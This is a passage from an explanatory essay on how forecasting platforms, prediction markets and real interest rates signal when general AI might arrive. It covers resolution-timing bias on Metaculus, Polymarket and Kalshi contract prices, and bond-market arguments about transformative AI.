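They also point to questions that could be settled early only with a "no", such as whether something will last until a given date. Forecasts on these questions were too low, as their theory predicts. They argue that an ordinary bias in judgement wouldn't reverse when the question is reversed, but a tendency to overestimate how often things change would. Someone with that bias will give too high a chance that a government will fall and too low a chance that it will survive.

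Whatever the cause, the bias is large compared with the effects of using real money in the earlier studies. Poor calibration added about 0.011 to the Brier score for unscheduled events and 0.002 for scheduled ones. The difference, 0.009, is larger than Kalshi's apparent advantage of roughly 0.005 on matched questions.

Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to grow the longer a question stays open, and Metaculus's two questions on general AI are scheduled to close in about 2200. Anyone who thinks general AI won't arrive for a hundred years will never receive a score for saying so, while someone who predicts 2028 could soon be proved right. If forecasters respond to this incentive, Metaculus's dates are too early. Nobody can check this yet, because the questions haven't resolved and were not in the data.

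The simplest remedy is to set a date in advance and give out the points only then, even if the event happens much earlier. Metaculus could do this with a series of questions on whether general AI will exist on 1 January of 2028, 2030, 2035 and so on. Hoga and Lehmann prefer this to their other ideas, such as increasing the reward over time to make up for the wait, which would require knowing how impatient each forecaster is. But a fixed date can't remove informal rewards, since someone who correctly predicts a breakthrough becomes famous when it happens.

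### Deadlines with money behind them

Real money doesn't seem to make markets much better at timing. Fan and colleagues studied Polymarket's conflict contracts and found that only about an eighth of the information in prices was about timing. They give the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 as an example. A week beforehand, traders correctly thought a strike was likely but expected it later. They gave a 75% chance to a strike by the end of the year and 63% by the end of March, but only 20% by 28 February.

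Almost all of the useful information on timing came from days when traders already thought the event more likely than not. When they gave it less than a 20% chance, their prices predicted the date less accurately than assuming it was equally likely to happen on any remaining day. Even so, accounts' profits and losses from timing came to $836 million, more than the $662 million from being right or wrong about whether the event would happen at all.

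The same method applies to AGI announcements. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists another Kalshi contract, which pays out if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. In the last column, the price for the final deadline is unchanged, but the daily chance of an announcement, if there hasn't been one yet, is constant.

| Contract | Deadline | Price | Price if every day were equally likely |
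|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI, April 2026 | Before 2027 | 15% | 10% |
| | Before 2028 | 26% | 23% |
| | Before 2030 | 44% | 44% |
| Any company announces AGI, June 2026 | Before 2029 | 64% | 52% |
| | Before 2030 | 71% | 64% |
| | Before 2031 | 73% | 73% |

Traders in the OpenAI contract stayed close to the constant rate, while those betting on any company strongly favoured the next two and a half years. At these prices, if no company has announced AGI by the start of 2030, the chance that one will do so that year is only about 7%. Such a low chance makes more sense if AGI is a slogan, which companies will either use soon or decide to avoid, than if it is a technology that keeps improving.

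A single price is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. A reader who saw only that a market gave OpenAI a 44% chance of announcing AGI before 2030 couldn't tell whether traders expected the announcement next month or in 2029.

### What bond prices might reveal

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish propose avoiding some of these problems by using a much larger market, the one for government bonds. A real interest rate is what savers earn after inflation. If people expect AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer higher real rates to attract savings.

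A standard formula in economics makes this more precise:

real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven spending × growth) + yearly risk of extinction

Suppose impatience is 1% a year and the aversion term is 1. With growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. An extinction risk of 2% a year raises it to 5%. Metaculus's median forecast for world growth five years after AGI is 7.4%, although only 35 people answered. If growth stayed at 2% until late 2030 and then ran at 7.4%, it would average 6.7% over thirty years, and the thirty-year interest rate should be nearly 8% without extinction risk.

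Actual rates have been much lower. Thirty-year inflation-protected US bonds paid less than 2% in early 2023 and roughly 2.5% in 2025. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in early 2023, they concluded that investors weren't expecting AI to transform the economy, for better or worse, in the next 30 years. They also presented evidence from many countries that long-term real rates rise when people expect faster growth.

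A bet on interest rates has a major advantage over a contract on AGI because it can pay out before the AI arrives. Suppose a bond promises a single inflation-protected payment in thirty years. If the real interest rate rises from 2% to 5%, the bond's price immediately falls by 58%. An investor who had bet against the bond would profit as soon as other investors started to expect transformative AI, while money was still useful.

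But this works only if other investors change their minds in time. If they don't take the idea seriously until the technology is nearly here, someone who bets against bonds could lose money for years. If AI causes extinction without warning, the bet never pays. Most bond traders have probably never tried to forecast AI, and the few who have may control too little money to move such a huge market.

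Interest rates can also be a misleading sign of what investors expect from AI. Heavy government borrowing can raise them even if nobody expects an AI boom. People who fear losing their wages to AI may save more, which would push rates down as they became more certain that it was coming. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at US bonds around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term rates typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their simple model, this means that investors came to expect less growth or saw extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. It could also mean that the model leaves out something important, such as saving in case of unemployment.

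The definition of general AI is a problem here too. Interest rates can at best indicate when investors expect much faster growth or a serious risk of extinction. An AI could pass the Turing test, answer the exam questions and build the model car without causing either. So low rates are compatible with the November 2030 date on Metaculus if the economy takes much longer to change than Metaculus's forecasters expect.
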